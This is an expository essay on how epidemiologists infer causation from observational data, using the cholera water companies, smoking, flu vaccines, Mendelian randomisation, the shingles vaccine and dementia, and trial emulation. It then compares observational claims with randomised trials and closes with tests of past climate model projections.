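Unlike cosmologists, epidemiologists have plenty of cases to study, but they often can't deal with confounders by assigning people to groups at random, because it would be unethical to assign anyone to smoke for 30 years or drink sewage. Each of their several other ways of looking for causes relies on an assumption that may be false, and the better studies include a check that would probably fail if the assumption were false.

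### A useless pill that seems to save lives

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half are health-conscious, and 80% of them take a certain pill, compared with 20% of the others. The pill does nothing. Over the next few years, 5% of the health-conscious and 15% of the others die, whether or not they take it.

| | Takers | Deaths among takers | Non-takers | Deaths among non-takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
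| Health-conscious | 400 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Others | 100 | 15 | 400 | 60 |
| Everyone | 500 | 35 (7%) | 500 | 65 (13%) |

The pill appears to cut the risk of death almost in half because most people who take it are health-conscious and most who don't are not.

An investigator who knows who is health-conscious can correct this. She works out the risk for takers in each group separately, then averages the two risks using each group's share of the whole population:

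risk if everyone took the pill = (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 15%) = 10%

The same sum for non-takers also gives 10%, so the false benefit disappears. The original 7% came from weighting the two risks by the mix of people who happened to take the pill, 80% and 20%. In general, the adjustment formula is

P(death if everyone is treated) = Σ P(death | treated, group) × P(group)

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. Each group must contain both treated and untreated people, and within a group the two must be alike in everything else that affects the risk of death.

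If nobody recorded who was health-conscious, the investigator cannot use the formula. She has only the 7% and the 13%, the same figures she would see if the pill worked, and a bigger study would not help.

Recording it inaccurately helps only a little. Suppose she uses a questionnaire that puts 20% of each group in the wrong category. Adjusting for the answers gives 7.8% for takers and 12.2% for non-takers, so almost three-quarters of the false difference remains. Epidemiologists who say they "adjusted for" wealth or diet have usually adjusted for a rough measure of it.

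Investigators can also adjust for the wrong thing. If a drug saves lives by lowering blood pressure, comparing only people with the same blood pressure after treatment will hide the benefit. Investigators therefore need some idea of what causes what before they start, and they can't get it from the table of deaths.

### Two water companies

Sometimes people end up in groups that are comparable with little adjustment. The physician John Snow found such a case in London during the cholera epidemic of 1854. Most doctors blamed cholera on foul air, but Snow thought people caught it by swallowing something from the bodies of the sick, often in drinking water.

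Two water companies, Lambeth and the Southwark and Vauxhall, had laid pipes down many of the same streets in south London. Both had taken their water from the part of the Thames that received the city's sewage, but in 1852 only Lambeth moved its intake upstream, beyond the sewage. Neighbours who breathed the same air now drank different water, and Snow wrote that they had been divided "without their choice, and, in most cases, without their knowledge."

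If foul air caused cholera, the two companies' customers should have died at about the same rate. Snow and an assistant went to the houses where people had died and asked who supplied the water. Many residents didn't know, so Snow used a chemical test for salt, since Southwark and Vauxhall's water contained about 40 times as much as Lambeth's.

| First seven weeks of the epidemic | Southwark and Vauxhall | Lambeth |
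|---|---|---|
| Houses supplied | 40,046 | 26,107 |
| Deaths from cholera | 1,263 | 98 |
| Deaths per 10,000 houses | 315 | 37 |

The comparison assumes that the two companies' customers were otherwise alike. This was doubtful in places, because Snow's totals included districts that only one of the companies served. But if the assumption was right, the two groups should have died at about the same rate in the epidemic of 1848–49, when both companies supplied dirty water. In 1856 the government's medical officer, John Simon, reported that 118 of every 10,000 Southwark and Vauxhall customers had died in that epidemic, compared with 125 of every 10,000 Lambeth customers. In the later epidemic, the figures were 130 and 37.

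Simon's ratio for the later epidemic, about 3.5 to 1, is smaller than Snow's 8.5 to 1 because it covers the whole epidemic. Snow had expected the gap to narrow as the disease also spread in other ways, such as from person to person. Both ratios are very hard to explain by foul air.

### How common would a hidden cause have to be?

Londoners chose for themselves whether to smoke. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients of similar ages who had other diseases. Only two of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others.

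People who already have cancer might remember their smoking differently, so in 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors to ask about their smoking habits, then recorded the causes of death among the roughly 40,000 who replied. If smoking and lung cancer were unconnected, smokers should have died of lung cancer no more often than non-smokers. By 1956 the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among non-smokers and 1.66 among the heaviest smokers, about 24 times as high.

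The statistician Ronald Fisher, who had done more than anyone to establish randomised experiments, was not convinced. He suggested that some people inherit genes that both make them want to smoke and give them lung cancer. To show that genes affect smoking, he cited German data on twins. Only 24% of identical pairs had clearly different smoking habits, compared with 51% of non-identical pairs.

This was a reasonable objection, and Doll and Hill could not adjust for a gene that nobody had identified. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied by asking how strong such a gene would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that a fraction p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, and that the risk of lung cancer is r for carriers and s for everyone else. Then

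smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = [p₁r + (1 − p₁)s] ÷ [p₀r + (1 − p₀)s]

This ratio is largest, at p₁ ÷ p₀, when s is zero, meaning that only carriers get the disease. Cornfield and his colleagues took smokers' risk to be nine times that of non-smokers. To explain this, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 20% of non-smokers carried it, at least 180% of smokers would have to, which is impossible. If 5% of non-smokers and 90% of smokers carried it, it would also have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by about 19.

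Nobody had found anything that came close. The calculation did not prove that there was no such gene, but it turned a vague suspicion into a quantitative claim that geneticists could eventually test. In 2008, three groups reported variants on chromosome 15 that are linked to both heavier smoking and lung cancer. Fisher was therefore right that such genes exist, but each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%.

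If Fisher's explanation is right and smoking is harmless, an identical twin who smokes should also be no more likely to get lung cancer than one who does not, because they share their genes. Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues tested this in 2017 with Nordic twin registers. In identical pairs where only one twin had smoked, the smoker's rate of lung cancer was 5.4 times as high as the other twin's, with a 95% range of 2.1 to 14.

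Cornfield's argument works well for smoking because the association is so large, but it does little to rule out a hidden factor when the association is weaker. In the pill example, non-takers died 1.86 times as often as takers, so a hidden factor could explain the difference only if it was at least 1.86 times as common among non-takers. Indifference to health was four times as common among them, well above that minimum. Many published associations between diet and disease are weaker than the one in this example.

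### Fewer deaths before the influenza season

In the 1990s and early 2000s, many studies found that older people vaccinated against influenza were about half as likely to die during the winter as those who weren't. But Lone Simonsen and colleagues estimated in 2005 that influenza caused fewer than 10% of winter deaths among older Americans, so even a perfect vaccine could not have prevented half of those deaths.

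Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, tested for confounding with a negative control, a check for a benefit where there should be none. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 or over for eight years and compared deaths before, during and after each influenza season. Outside the season, a vaccine cannot prevent influenza deaths because there is hardly any influenza about.

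| Risk for vaccinated people relative to unvaccinated people | Before the season | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospital treatment for pneumonia or influenza | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The influenza vaccine appeared to prevent 61% of deaths before the influenza season began, a larger share than during it. This is probably because people close to death in the autumn tend not to get vaccinated. Many of them die within a few months, and the remaining unvaccinated people are more like the vaccinated ones, which would explain why the false benefit shrinks over the year.

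That pattern allows a rough check for whether the vaccine also had a real effect. If the bias were the only cause and faded steadily, the figure for deaths during the season should be about midway between 0.39 and 0.74, or 0.54 (the square root of their product). A vaccine that also prevented many deaths would have pushed the figure well below this, but it was 0.56. The comparison is far too crude to detect a vaccine that prevents, say, one winter death in 20, so it does not show that the vaccine is useless.

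Jackson and colleagues also adjusted for the illnesses in people's medical records, which made the vaccine look even better. Doctors urge patients with heart or lung disease to get vaccinated, so adjusting for those diagnoses makes the vaccinated group look even healthier. Medical records contain much less information about whether someone can still get out of bed. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, a study of about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, also found that the apparent benefit was larger before the flu season and that adjustment increased it.

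A negative control is informative only if the vaccine has no effect on the control outcome, and some researchers disputed that assumption. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* (2015), a review of the argument, cites Hak and colleagues' suggestion that some influenza circulates before and after the main season and that its effects on mortality can last for months. That could explain a small benefit out of season, but it can't easily explain why the benefit was largest before the season, when there was least influenza to prevent. The review also describes a study by Wong and colleagues, who applied a quasi-random comparison to data that others had analysed with standard methods. The out-of-season benefit disappeared, as expected if confounding had caused it.

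### Inherited variants as a lottery

Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one of them, more or less at random. If a variant raises cholesterol, some people have higher cholesterol than others because of a variant they inherited by chance, before they had formed any habits. Using this chance inheritance to look for causes is called Mendelian randomisation. George Davey Smith and Shah Ebrahim made the case for it in 2003.

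An investigator can estimate the effect of cholesterol on heart attacks by dividing a genetic variant's effect on heart attacks by its effect on cholesterol. The estimate is right only if the variant affects heart attacks only through cholesterol, and if people who carry it don't differ from people who don't in another relevant way, such as ancestry.

The best-known test compared two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. People with a lot of LDL have more heart attacks and people with a lot of HDL have fewer, so doctors called HDL "good cholesterol" and drug companies looked for ways to raise it. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant of the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. Carriers had more HDL than other people but otherwise similar risk factors. If HDL protected the heart as much as ordinary comparisons implied, carriers should have had 13% lower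 odds of a heart attack. Among about 21,000 people who had had heart attacks and 95,000 who had not, carriers' odds were 1% lower, with an uncertainty range from 12% lower to 11% higher.

Voight's team then combined many variants for each kind of cholesterol.

| Odds of a heart attack for each standard deviation more of | Ordinary comparison | Inherited variants |
|---|---|---|
| LDL cholesterol | 54% higher | 113% higher (69% to 169% higher) |
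| HDL cholesterol | 38% lower | 7% lower (32% lower to 26% higher) |

The LDL association was stronger in the genetic analysis, probably because the variants act from birth, while a blood test measures LDL on one day in middle age. The HDL association mostly disappeared, although the range for the combined variants is wide. The result for the single lipase variant is stronger evidence because it excludes the 13% reduction expected from the ordinary comparisons.

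Drug trials then tested the same idea. In a trial of about 12,000 patients, evacetrapib more than doubled HDL, but 12.9% of those who took it had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 12.8% on placebo. This agrees with what the variants had suggested about HDL. But the drug also lowered LDL by about 31%, which should have reduced these events if the finding about LDL is right. The trial may have been too short to show that benefit. Patients who took a similar drug, anacetrapib, for about four years had 9% fewer coronary events, roughly the reduction expected from its effect on the harmful kinds of cholesterol.

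Investigators cannot easily be sure that a variant affects a disease by only one route. Many genes have several effects, and some variants that raise HDL also change other fats in the blood. Investigators can check whether many different variants lead to the same conclusion, since the variants are unlikely to all have the same side effects. They can also compare siblings, who inherit their genes from the same parents, which removes differences in ancestry.

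### A birthday that decided who got a vaccine

The herpes zoster virus, which causes chickenpox, stays in the nerves for life and can return as shingles. Some researchers suspect that it also contributes to dementia. People who have had a shingles vaccine get less dementia, but the influenza studies show why that alone is weak evidence that the vaccine prevents it. *Recombinant zoster vaccine is associated with a reduced risk of dementia* reports that 65,800 Californians who had the shingles vaccine had a 51% lower rate of dementia than unvaccinated people, but only a 27% lower rate than people who had been given a vaccine against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough. The second comparison is fairer because both groups had accepted a vaccine. It suggests that much of the first difference came from other differences between people who accept vaccines and people who don't.

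In *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia*, Eyting, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a birth-date cutoff to avoid comparing people who chose vaccination with people who didn't. When Wales began offering a live shingles vaccine on 1 September 2013, people born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible for at least a year, while people born earlier never became eligible. Only 0.01% of those born a week too early ever got the vaccine, compared with 47.2% of those born a week later.

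The two groups should be alike in everything except a week of age and access to the vaccine. Too few people are born in a single week to show a difference in dementia, so Eyting and colleagues included people born up to about two and a half years either side of the cut-off date. They used a regression discontinuity design, fitting a line through the rates of dementia on each side to allow for the effect of age, then measuring the step between the two lines at the cut-off.

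Over seven years, being eligible lowered the probability of a dementia diagnosis by 1.3 percentage points (95% range 0.2 to 2.7). Only about half of the eligible people got the vaccine, so the effect of getting it must be larger. Eyting and colleagues estimated that effect by dividing the step in dementia by the step in vaccination, much as in Mendelian randomisation. The result was a reduction of 3.5 points (0.6 to 7.1), or a fifth of all cases. Dividing 1.3 by the vaccination step of 0.472 gives 2.8 instead, because the 3.5 was calculated from a narrower window, of about 91 weeks on each side rather than 134.

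The design requires that nothing else relevant changes at the same birthday. That can be checked in several ways:

- The step in shingles matched what earlier randomised trials had found. Getting the vaccine lowered the probability of shingles by 2.3 points, or 37%.
- There was generally no step in other common diseases, in other vaccinations or in the use of statins.
- The same birthday in other years, when no shingles programme was starting, produced no step in dementia.
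- People on either side of the date had had the same amount of dementia in the seven years before the programme.

These results make confounding an unlikely explanation, but they do less to exclude chance, because the lower end of the range was not far from zero. The effect was much stronger in women than in men, although the vaccine prevented shingles about equally well in both. Eyting and colleagues point out that live vaccines often have different side benefits in women, and that their estimate for men was imprecise.

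The same research group found similar results elsewhere. *The effect of herpes zoster vaccination on the occurrence of deaths* (Michalik, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the 1933 birthday cut-off to death certificates from England and Wales. According to Eyting and colleagues, eligibility prevented about 1 in 20 dementia deaths over nine years. *Effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia occurrence* used the same design in Australia, where people who turned 80 just before November 2016 missed a free vaccine. In Ontario, Pomirchy, Chung and colleagues (2026) again found less dementia among people on the eligible side of the cut-off. The difference was about 2 percentage points over roughly five years, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates.

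### The missing step in England

In June 2026 a different group, including Fergus Hamilton and George Davey Smith, reported no effect on dementia. They used the same cut-off with hospital records from England, which had introduced the vaccine in almost the same way as Wales. Munro, in *The truth about the shingles vaccine and dementia*, puts the number of people at 6.3 million, roughly 20 times the Welsh sample. Shingles fell at the cut-off, but dementia did not. Prasad, in *The Shingles vaccine DOES NOT reduce dementia in England*, gives the fall in shingles as 0.12 percentage points over eight years.

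One possible explanation is that English hospital records miss many people with dementia whom family doctors' records would include. But if hospitals miss cases at random, the relative effect should stay the same. If they missed half, for example, the Welsh drop of 1.3 percentage points would shrink to 0.65, but recorded cases would still fall by 8.5%, which should have been easy to see in so large a population. Munro adds that the Welsh effect remains when researchers use only hospital data. His other argument, that the English data must be good enough because they show the effect on shingles, is weaker, because records can be reliable for one disease and not for another.

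Munro and Prasad also find the Welsh result implausible because the benefit began to appear after a little more than a year, whereas dementia takes many years to develop. That would be very fast for preventing the disease, but less so for slowing it in people who already have it. *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages* reports such a slowing, with fewer deaths from dementia among people already diagnosed. However, it uses the same Welsh cut-off, so if the step at that cut-off was a fluke, the later result may be part of the same fluke.

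Analysts using this design must choose how wide a window to use and what shape of line to fit. According to Prasad, Hamilton's team tried to make the Welsh effect disappear by varying such choices, but this changed only its size, not its direction. The Welsh step therefore seems to be in the data, whatever caused it. The conflicting results also can't be explained simply as a disagreement between Wales and England, because about 95% of the people covered by the death certificates lived in England. In largely the same population, the same birthday gave a step in deaths from dementia but none in hospital diagnoses of it.

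The English result should considerably lower confidence in a reduction of a fifth, because it comes from the largest data set and a separate team. A smaller effect could fit the evidence better. The Welsh range for the effect of eligibility alone went down to a relative reduction of 1.9%, which would be much harder to detect in England. Heen, Øverbø and colleagues (2026) reviewed both sides in September in *Efficacy and Effectiveness of the Recombinant Zoster Vaccine Against Herpes Zoster* and concluded that causality remains uncertain.

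Heen and colleagues list randomised trials in Denmark and Finland, and another planned in Norway. Munro says the Danish trial will need more than 100,000 people, and is possible only because Denmark doesn't routinely offer a shingles vaccine. In Britain or the United States, researchers would have to withhold a vaccine that is known to prevent shingles. They could instead compare the old vaccine with the new one, but if both prevented dementia equally well, the trial would show no difference. The Danish trial uses the new vaccine, which contains a single viral protein instead of live virus. If this vaccine fails to prevent dementia, the Welsh result could still hold for the live vaccine, which its manufacturer discontinued in 2024.

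## How often randomised trials confirm observational health claims

The Danish trial of the shingles vaccine will experimentally test an observational claim. Astronomers, cosmologists and climatologists can seldom run such tests. Medical researchers have run many, so they can estimate how often observational claims about treatments turn out to be wrong.

### Six famous claims

The best-known estimate comes from *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005), in which Ioannidis collected 49 studies of treatments and preventive measures. All had appeared in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 and had more than 1,000 citations each, and 45 claimed that the treatment worked. He then looked for later studies that were larger or better controlled. He counted a claim as contradicted if the later studies found no benefit, and as weakened if they found at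 most half the original benefit, or found that it was short-lived or applied to fewer patients.

| Original study | Claims | Contradicted | Weakened | Replicated or never retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 39 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Not randomised | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Later research therefore contradicted or weakened five of the six non-randomised claims (83%), compared with nine of the 39 randomised ones (23%). With only six non-randomised claims, though, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%.

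The six claims were not independent. Two came from 1993 studies of vitamin E and heart disease, one of which used the same group of American nurses as a third study, on hormones. Two other studies described only nine and 22 patients, so they were not epidemiology in the usual sense. Of the six claims, only the one from the study of 22 patients, who had a rare leukaemia, held up. The last claim linked plant compounds called flavonoids to 68% less heart disease. The correction to 20% came from larger cohort studies, which also follow groups of people over time, rather than from a trial.

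Ioannidis also chose studies because they were famous. Striking results attract citations, and a result is more likely to be striking if luck has exaggerated it. He left out studies of risk factors, which excluded the research on smoking and lung cancer. His figures are a reason for caution about celebrated treatments, but they are not an error rate for epidemiology as a whole.

### Imitating trials with insurance records

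For the RCT-DUPLICATE project, reported in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), Wang and Schneeweiss started with 32 drug trials and tested whether analyses of American insurance records would have produced the same results.

They used a method called target trial emulation. The researcher first specifies the trial that would answer the question, including who may enter, which drugs to compare, what outcome to count and when to start counting. She then searches the records for patients who met the entry rules on the day they began one of the drugs, and follows them from that day. Patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs, so she still has to adjust for confounders. She uses each patient's records to estimate the probability that a doctor would prescribe one drug rather than the other, then pairs patients who had nearly the same probability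 but took different drugs.

In the LEADER trial, patients who took the diabetes drug liraglutide had a 13% lower rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than patients on placebo. Insurance databases have no placebo group, so the project compared liraglutide with another diabetes drug that should not affect the heart. Before matching, liraglutide users had a 43% lower rate. After matching on more than 100 characteristics, their rate was 18% lower, which is within the trial's range of 3% to 22%.

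Wang and Schneeweiss's team publicly registered each plan before looking at outcomes. They also checked 35 outcomes for which they knew roughly what to expect, and 29 came out as expected. But they had chosen trials that insurance records were likely to reproduce, and they classified the emulations as close or less close only after seeing the results.

The team already knew the results of 30 of the trials. They predicted the other two before the results were public, and both predictions agreed with the trials, although neither was at much risk of failing. CAROLINA compared two diabetes drugs, and the raw records already showed a difference of only 8%, so there was little confounding to remove. PRONOUNCE compared two prostate cancer drugs, and its result was compatible with anything from 41% fewer cardiovascular events to 179% more, so almost any prediction would have agreed with it.

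*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a review by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 publications, nearly all of them about drugs.

| | Pairs | Correlation with trial results | Estimate inside the trial's 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 66% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close emulations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
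| RCT-DUPLICATE, the rest | 16 | 0.53 | 50% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% |
| 2026 review, close emulations | 62 | 0.83 | 79% |

The emulations in the 2026 review erred about equally in both directions on average. Cancer trials may be harder to emulate. *Target trial emulation in oncology*, another review from 2026, found that only nine of 21 emulations both produced a result within the trial's range and matched the trial on whether the treatment had an effect.

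These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because nearly all the researchers knew the trial's result when they began, and only 17 of the 49 publications in the 2026 review had a publicly registered plan. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Lars Hemkens and colleagues of 16 observational studies that were published before the matching trials. Those studies exaggerated the treatments' effect on deaths by about 31% on average. They were not emulations, so weaker methods may explain some of the difference, but they are a better guide to how observational studies perform before the trial result is known.

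### When a trial and a cohort ask different questions

Defenders of observational research say that an observational study can disagree with a trial without being wrong, because the two may have involved different people or compared different things.

One of RCT-DUPLICATE's worst failures to reproduce a trial's result may be due to the trial's design. The IMPACT trial found that patients with chronic lung disease had 15% fewer attacks on a three-drug inhaler than on a two-drug one. In the insurance records, patients who started the three-drug inhaler had 13% more. Trial patients had to give up their usual inhalers on the day the trial began, and stopping an inhaler suddenly can bring on attacks. The trial therefore measured the new inhaler's effect in people who had just stopped other drugs, while most patients in ordinary care do not change treatment that way. Confounding could also explain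 the reversal, since doctors tend to give the three-drug inhaler to sicker patients.

*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a reanalysis of 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs, found that three features accounted for much of the disagreement: some trials required patients to stop an existing treatment, some started treatment in hospital, where insurance records do not list the drugs, and some tested slow-acting drugs that patients in ordinary care often stopped taking too soon. This supports the defenders of observational studies, but with 29 pairs and several possible explanations to choose from, some of the fit could be due to chance.

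Even if the defenders are right about the cause, a doctor reading a new observational study usually has no trial to compare it with, so she cannot tell whether the study answers her question.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study reported that, among 48,470 American women past menopause, those taking hormones had 44% less coronary heart disease than those who had never taken them. The Women's Health Initiative then gave 16,608 women either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. In July 2002 its investigators reported that the hormones had raised the rate of coronary disease by 29%, from about 30 to 37 cases a year per 10,000 women. They had stopped the trial after about five years, three years early, because the harms outweighed the benefits.

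Many people blamed confounding, since women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier. But another weakness of the nurses' study was that it compared women already taking hormones with women who weren't.

Suppose that 200 women in each group have badly narrowed arteries, and that 20% of such women have a heart attack each year. Hormones raise this to 50% in the first year and have no effect afterwards. In the first year, 100 users and 40 non-users have a heart attack. That leaves 100 vulnerable users and 160 vulnerable non-users, of whom 20 and 32 have a heart attack in the second year. A study that enrols only women without known heart disease, and whose users have already taken hormones for a year, would find 38% fewer heart attacks among users, even though hormones raised the two-year total from 72 to 120.

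In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as a target trial, following women from the time they started hormones. The estimated reduction in coronary disease shrank from 44% to 4%, with a confidence interval from a 22% reduction to an 18% increase. In the first two years, women who started hormones had 42% more coronary disease than those who didn't, although the confidence interval for that estimate also included no effect.

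The reanalysis used the same cohort and could adjust for much the same confounders, so most of the change probably came from the design. Hernán's team attributed most of the remaining disagreement with the WHI to differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up. The nurses had usually started hormones near menopause, while the women in the trial were 63 on average. However, Hernán's team knew the WHI result before they began.

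The WHI's data partly support the idea that timing matters. Jacques Rossouw and colleagues combined its two hormone trials in 2007. Women less than ten years past menopause had 24% less coronary disease on hormones, with a confidence interval from 50% less to 16% more. Women at least 20 years past menopause had 28% more. The interval for the first group is too wide to show that early treatment protects the heart.

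In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers of menopausal hormone therapy to remove statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label. The agency had added the warning after the Women's Health Initiative (WHI) trials. The new labels would advise starting therapy before age 60 or within ten years of menopause.

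A warning based on women in their sixties can mislead a woman of 50, so there was a reasonable case for changing it. But in its announcement, the health department also suggested that starting hormone therapy early might cut cardiovascular disease by as much as half. That is close to the 1991 estimate, and neither Hernán's reanalysis nor the trials support a benefit that large.

### Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease

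Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, mimics a gut hormone called GLP-1. Several studies of medical records found less dementia among people with type 2 diabetes who took drugs of this kind. In October 2024 Rong Xu and colleagues published a trial emulation based on the records of about a million Americans with diabetes. Over three years, people who started semaglutide had 40% to 70% fewer first diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease, depending on the comparison drug. The reduction was largest compared with insulin, which doctors often give to people with more advanced diabetes, and smallest compared with other GLP-1 drugs. Confounding would produce this pattern, although a real effect shared by all GLP-1 drugs could too.

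In 2022 Caroline Nørgaard and colleagues pooled randomised trials that had tested the heart safety of GLP-1 drugs in people with diabetes. They counted 15 cases of dementia in the groups taking the drugs and 32 in the placebo groups. But the number of cases was small, and the trials were not designed to study dementia.

Semaglutide's manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, had meanwhile enrolled 3,808 people with early Alzheimer's disease in two trials, EVOKE and EVOKE+. On 24 November 2025 the company announced that both had failed. *GLP-1 receptor agonists as potential disease-modifying agents in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease* summarises the full results, which give the average decline over two years on an 18-point scale of dementia symptoms.

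| | Decline on semaglutide | Decline on placebo | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVOKE | 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.08 (−0.35 to 0.20) |
| EVOKE+ | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.10 (−0.17 to 0.38) |

Even at the favourable ends of these ranges, semaglutide slowed the decline by only about 15% in EVOKE and 8% in EVOKE+.

*AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* calls the trials a falsification of a high-profile hypothesis. That is fair if the hypothesis was that semaglutide would help people who already have symptoms, but the studies of health records had examined whether it prevents a diagnosis in people with diabetes.

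Mecca (2026), in *Considering evoke and evoke+ outcomes for future Alzheimer's disease drug development*, argues that this difference may explain the conflict. Semaglutide reduces inflammation in the body, but the people in the trials did not start with raised inflammation, and relatively few had diabetes or diseased blood vessels in the brain. Another explanation, from *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties*, is that less than 0.1% of the drug gets from the blood into the fluid around the brain.

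These explanations lead to different predictions. If Mecca is right, semaglutide could still prevent dementia in people with diabetes by protecting their blood vessels. If a drug has to enter the brain to help, semaglutide should fail in people with diabetes too, and a related drug that does enter the brain should do better. The favourable results for semaglutide in studies of patient records would then need another explanation, such as confounding.

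The trials should still lower confidence in the record studies. Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, so a drug that cut diagnoses by 40% or more within three years would probably have to slow the disease in people whose brains were already affected. EVOKE tested for a similar effect and found no slowing. In *Popular GLP-1 weight loss drugs linked to potential effects on brain health* (Gray, 2026), the endocrinologist Shira Eytan says that the trials do not rule out prevention but that doctors cannot assume it. Researchers could test prevention by randomising people who have diabetes but not dementia and following them for long enough.

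### Vitamin E after the trials

Epidemiologists had a much clearer answer about vitamin E. The two cohort studies of 1993 had found 37% less heart disease in men and 41% less in women among those who had taken supplements for at least two years. In January 2000, the large HOPE trial found 5% more cardiovascular events with vitamin E than with placebo (95% confidence interval: 5% fewer to 16% more).

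In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (2007), Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis examined how other researchers responded. They sampled papers that cited either of the 1993 studies and judged whether each favoured vitamin E for preventing heart disease.

| Year of citing paper | Favourable | Undecided | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
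| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Five years after HOPE, half of the papers that cited the refuted studies still cited them with approval. Many of the researchers who wrote these papers may not have known about the trial, or may have preferred not to mention it. Among the papers from 2001 and 2005, 74% of those that did not cite HOPE were favourable, compared with 23% of those that did. The pattern was similar for beta-carotene after trials in the mid-1990s found that it did not prevent cancer. Ten of 16 papers citing the original claim in 2006 were still favourable, and nine of those ten cited none of the trials that contradicted it.

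Papers that cite an old study are more likely than others to agree with it, so these percentages overstate how many researchers still believed in vitamin E. By 2006 the two studies were getting a fifth as many citations as in 1997, compared with just over half for other papers from the same journal and year. Doctors can also change their practice much faster than the literature changes. Within a year of the WHI result, American prescriptions for the hormone pill tested in that trial fell by about two-thirds.

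Some authors did discuss the trials but gave reasons to discount them. Tatsioni and colleagues list several of these reasons, including that the trials had used synthetic instead of natural vitamin E, had treated people whose arteries were already diseased, or had not lasted long enough. Any of these objections could have been right, just as timing turned out to matter for hormones. But each one changed an auxiliary assumption and needed its own test.

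The Women's Health Study, published in 2005, gave natural vitamin E or a placebo to nearly 40,000 healthy women for about ten years. The vitamin group had 7% fewer major cardiovascular events, with a confidence interval from 18% fewer to 5% more, whereas the earlier cohort study had found 41% less heart disease in women who took vitamin E. The vitamin group also had 24% fewer cardiovascular deaths, but a similar trial in male doctors, published in 2008, found no such reduction.

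## Climatology: predicting the response of a single planet

Medical researchers could test vitamin E by giving it to some people and a placebo to others. Climatologists have only one Earth, and they cannot rerun the last century without coal and oil. Most of their predictions also depend on how much greenhouse gas people go on to emit.

### Separating the physics from the guess about emissions

A climate projection combines an assumption about future forcing with a model of how temperature responds. Forcing is a change imposed on the Earth's energy balance, for example by greenhouse gases or volcanic particles, and climatologists measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). If people burn less coal than climatologists assumed, the projection may be too warm even though the model was right.

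Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), separated the two for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. These came from 11 papers and the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Each test ran from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first.

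They first compared the projected warming with the measured warming. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, using

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

where 3.7 W/m² is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a modeller expects forcing to rise by 1.5 W/m² and projects 0.6 °C of warming, but forcing rises by only 1 W/m² and the world warms by 0.4 °C. Her temperature is 50% too high. Yet the implied response is about 1.5 °C both in her model and in the real world, so her physics passes.

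A projection passed if the 95% range for the difference between it and the observations included zero. Ten of the 17 passed on temperature alone, while four were too warm and three too cool. After the correction for forcing, 14 passed.

The correction improved accuracy less than one would expect from those numbers. Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Some projections from the 1970s scored lower after it, including one from 1970 that fell from 0.91 to 0.41, because two of their errors had cancelled out. The models left out the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them respond too strongly, but they also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak.

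A projection could also pass fairly easily where the observations were uncertain. The one in the IPCC's 2001 report passed the corrected test with a score that could plausibly range from −0.13 to 0.98. The 17 projections were not independent, since James Hansen's group at NASA made five of them.

RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, argued that the result should increase confidence that models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That is fair for the later models but gives too much credit to those of the early 1970s. Still, the early projections were risky in Popper's sense, because many people then thought the world had been cooling for decades and a forecast of steady warming could easily have failed.

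### Hansen's projection of 1988

Hansen presented his best-known projection, which had three scenarios, to the US Senate in June 1988. Forcing grew very fast in Scenario A and more slowly in Scenario B, which he thought was perhaps the most plausible. In Scenario C, governments cut emissions drastically and forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000.

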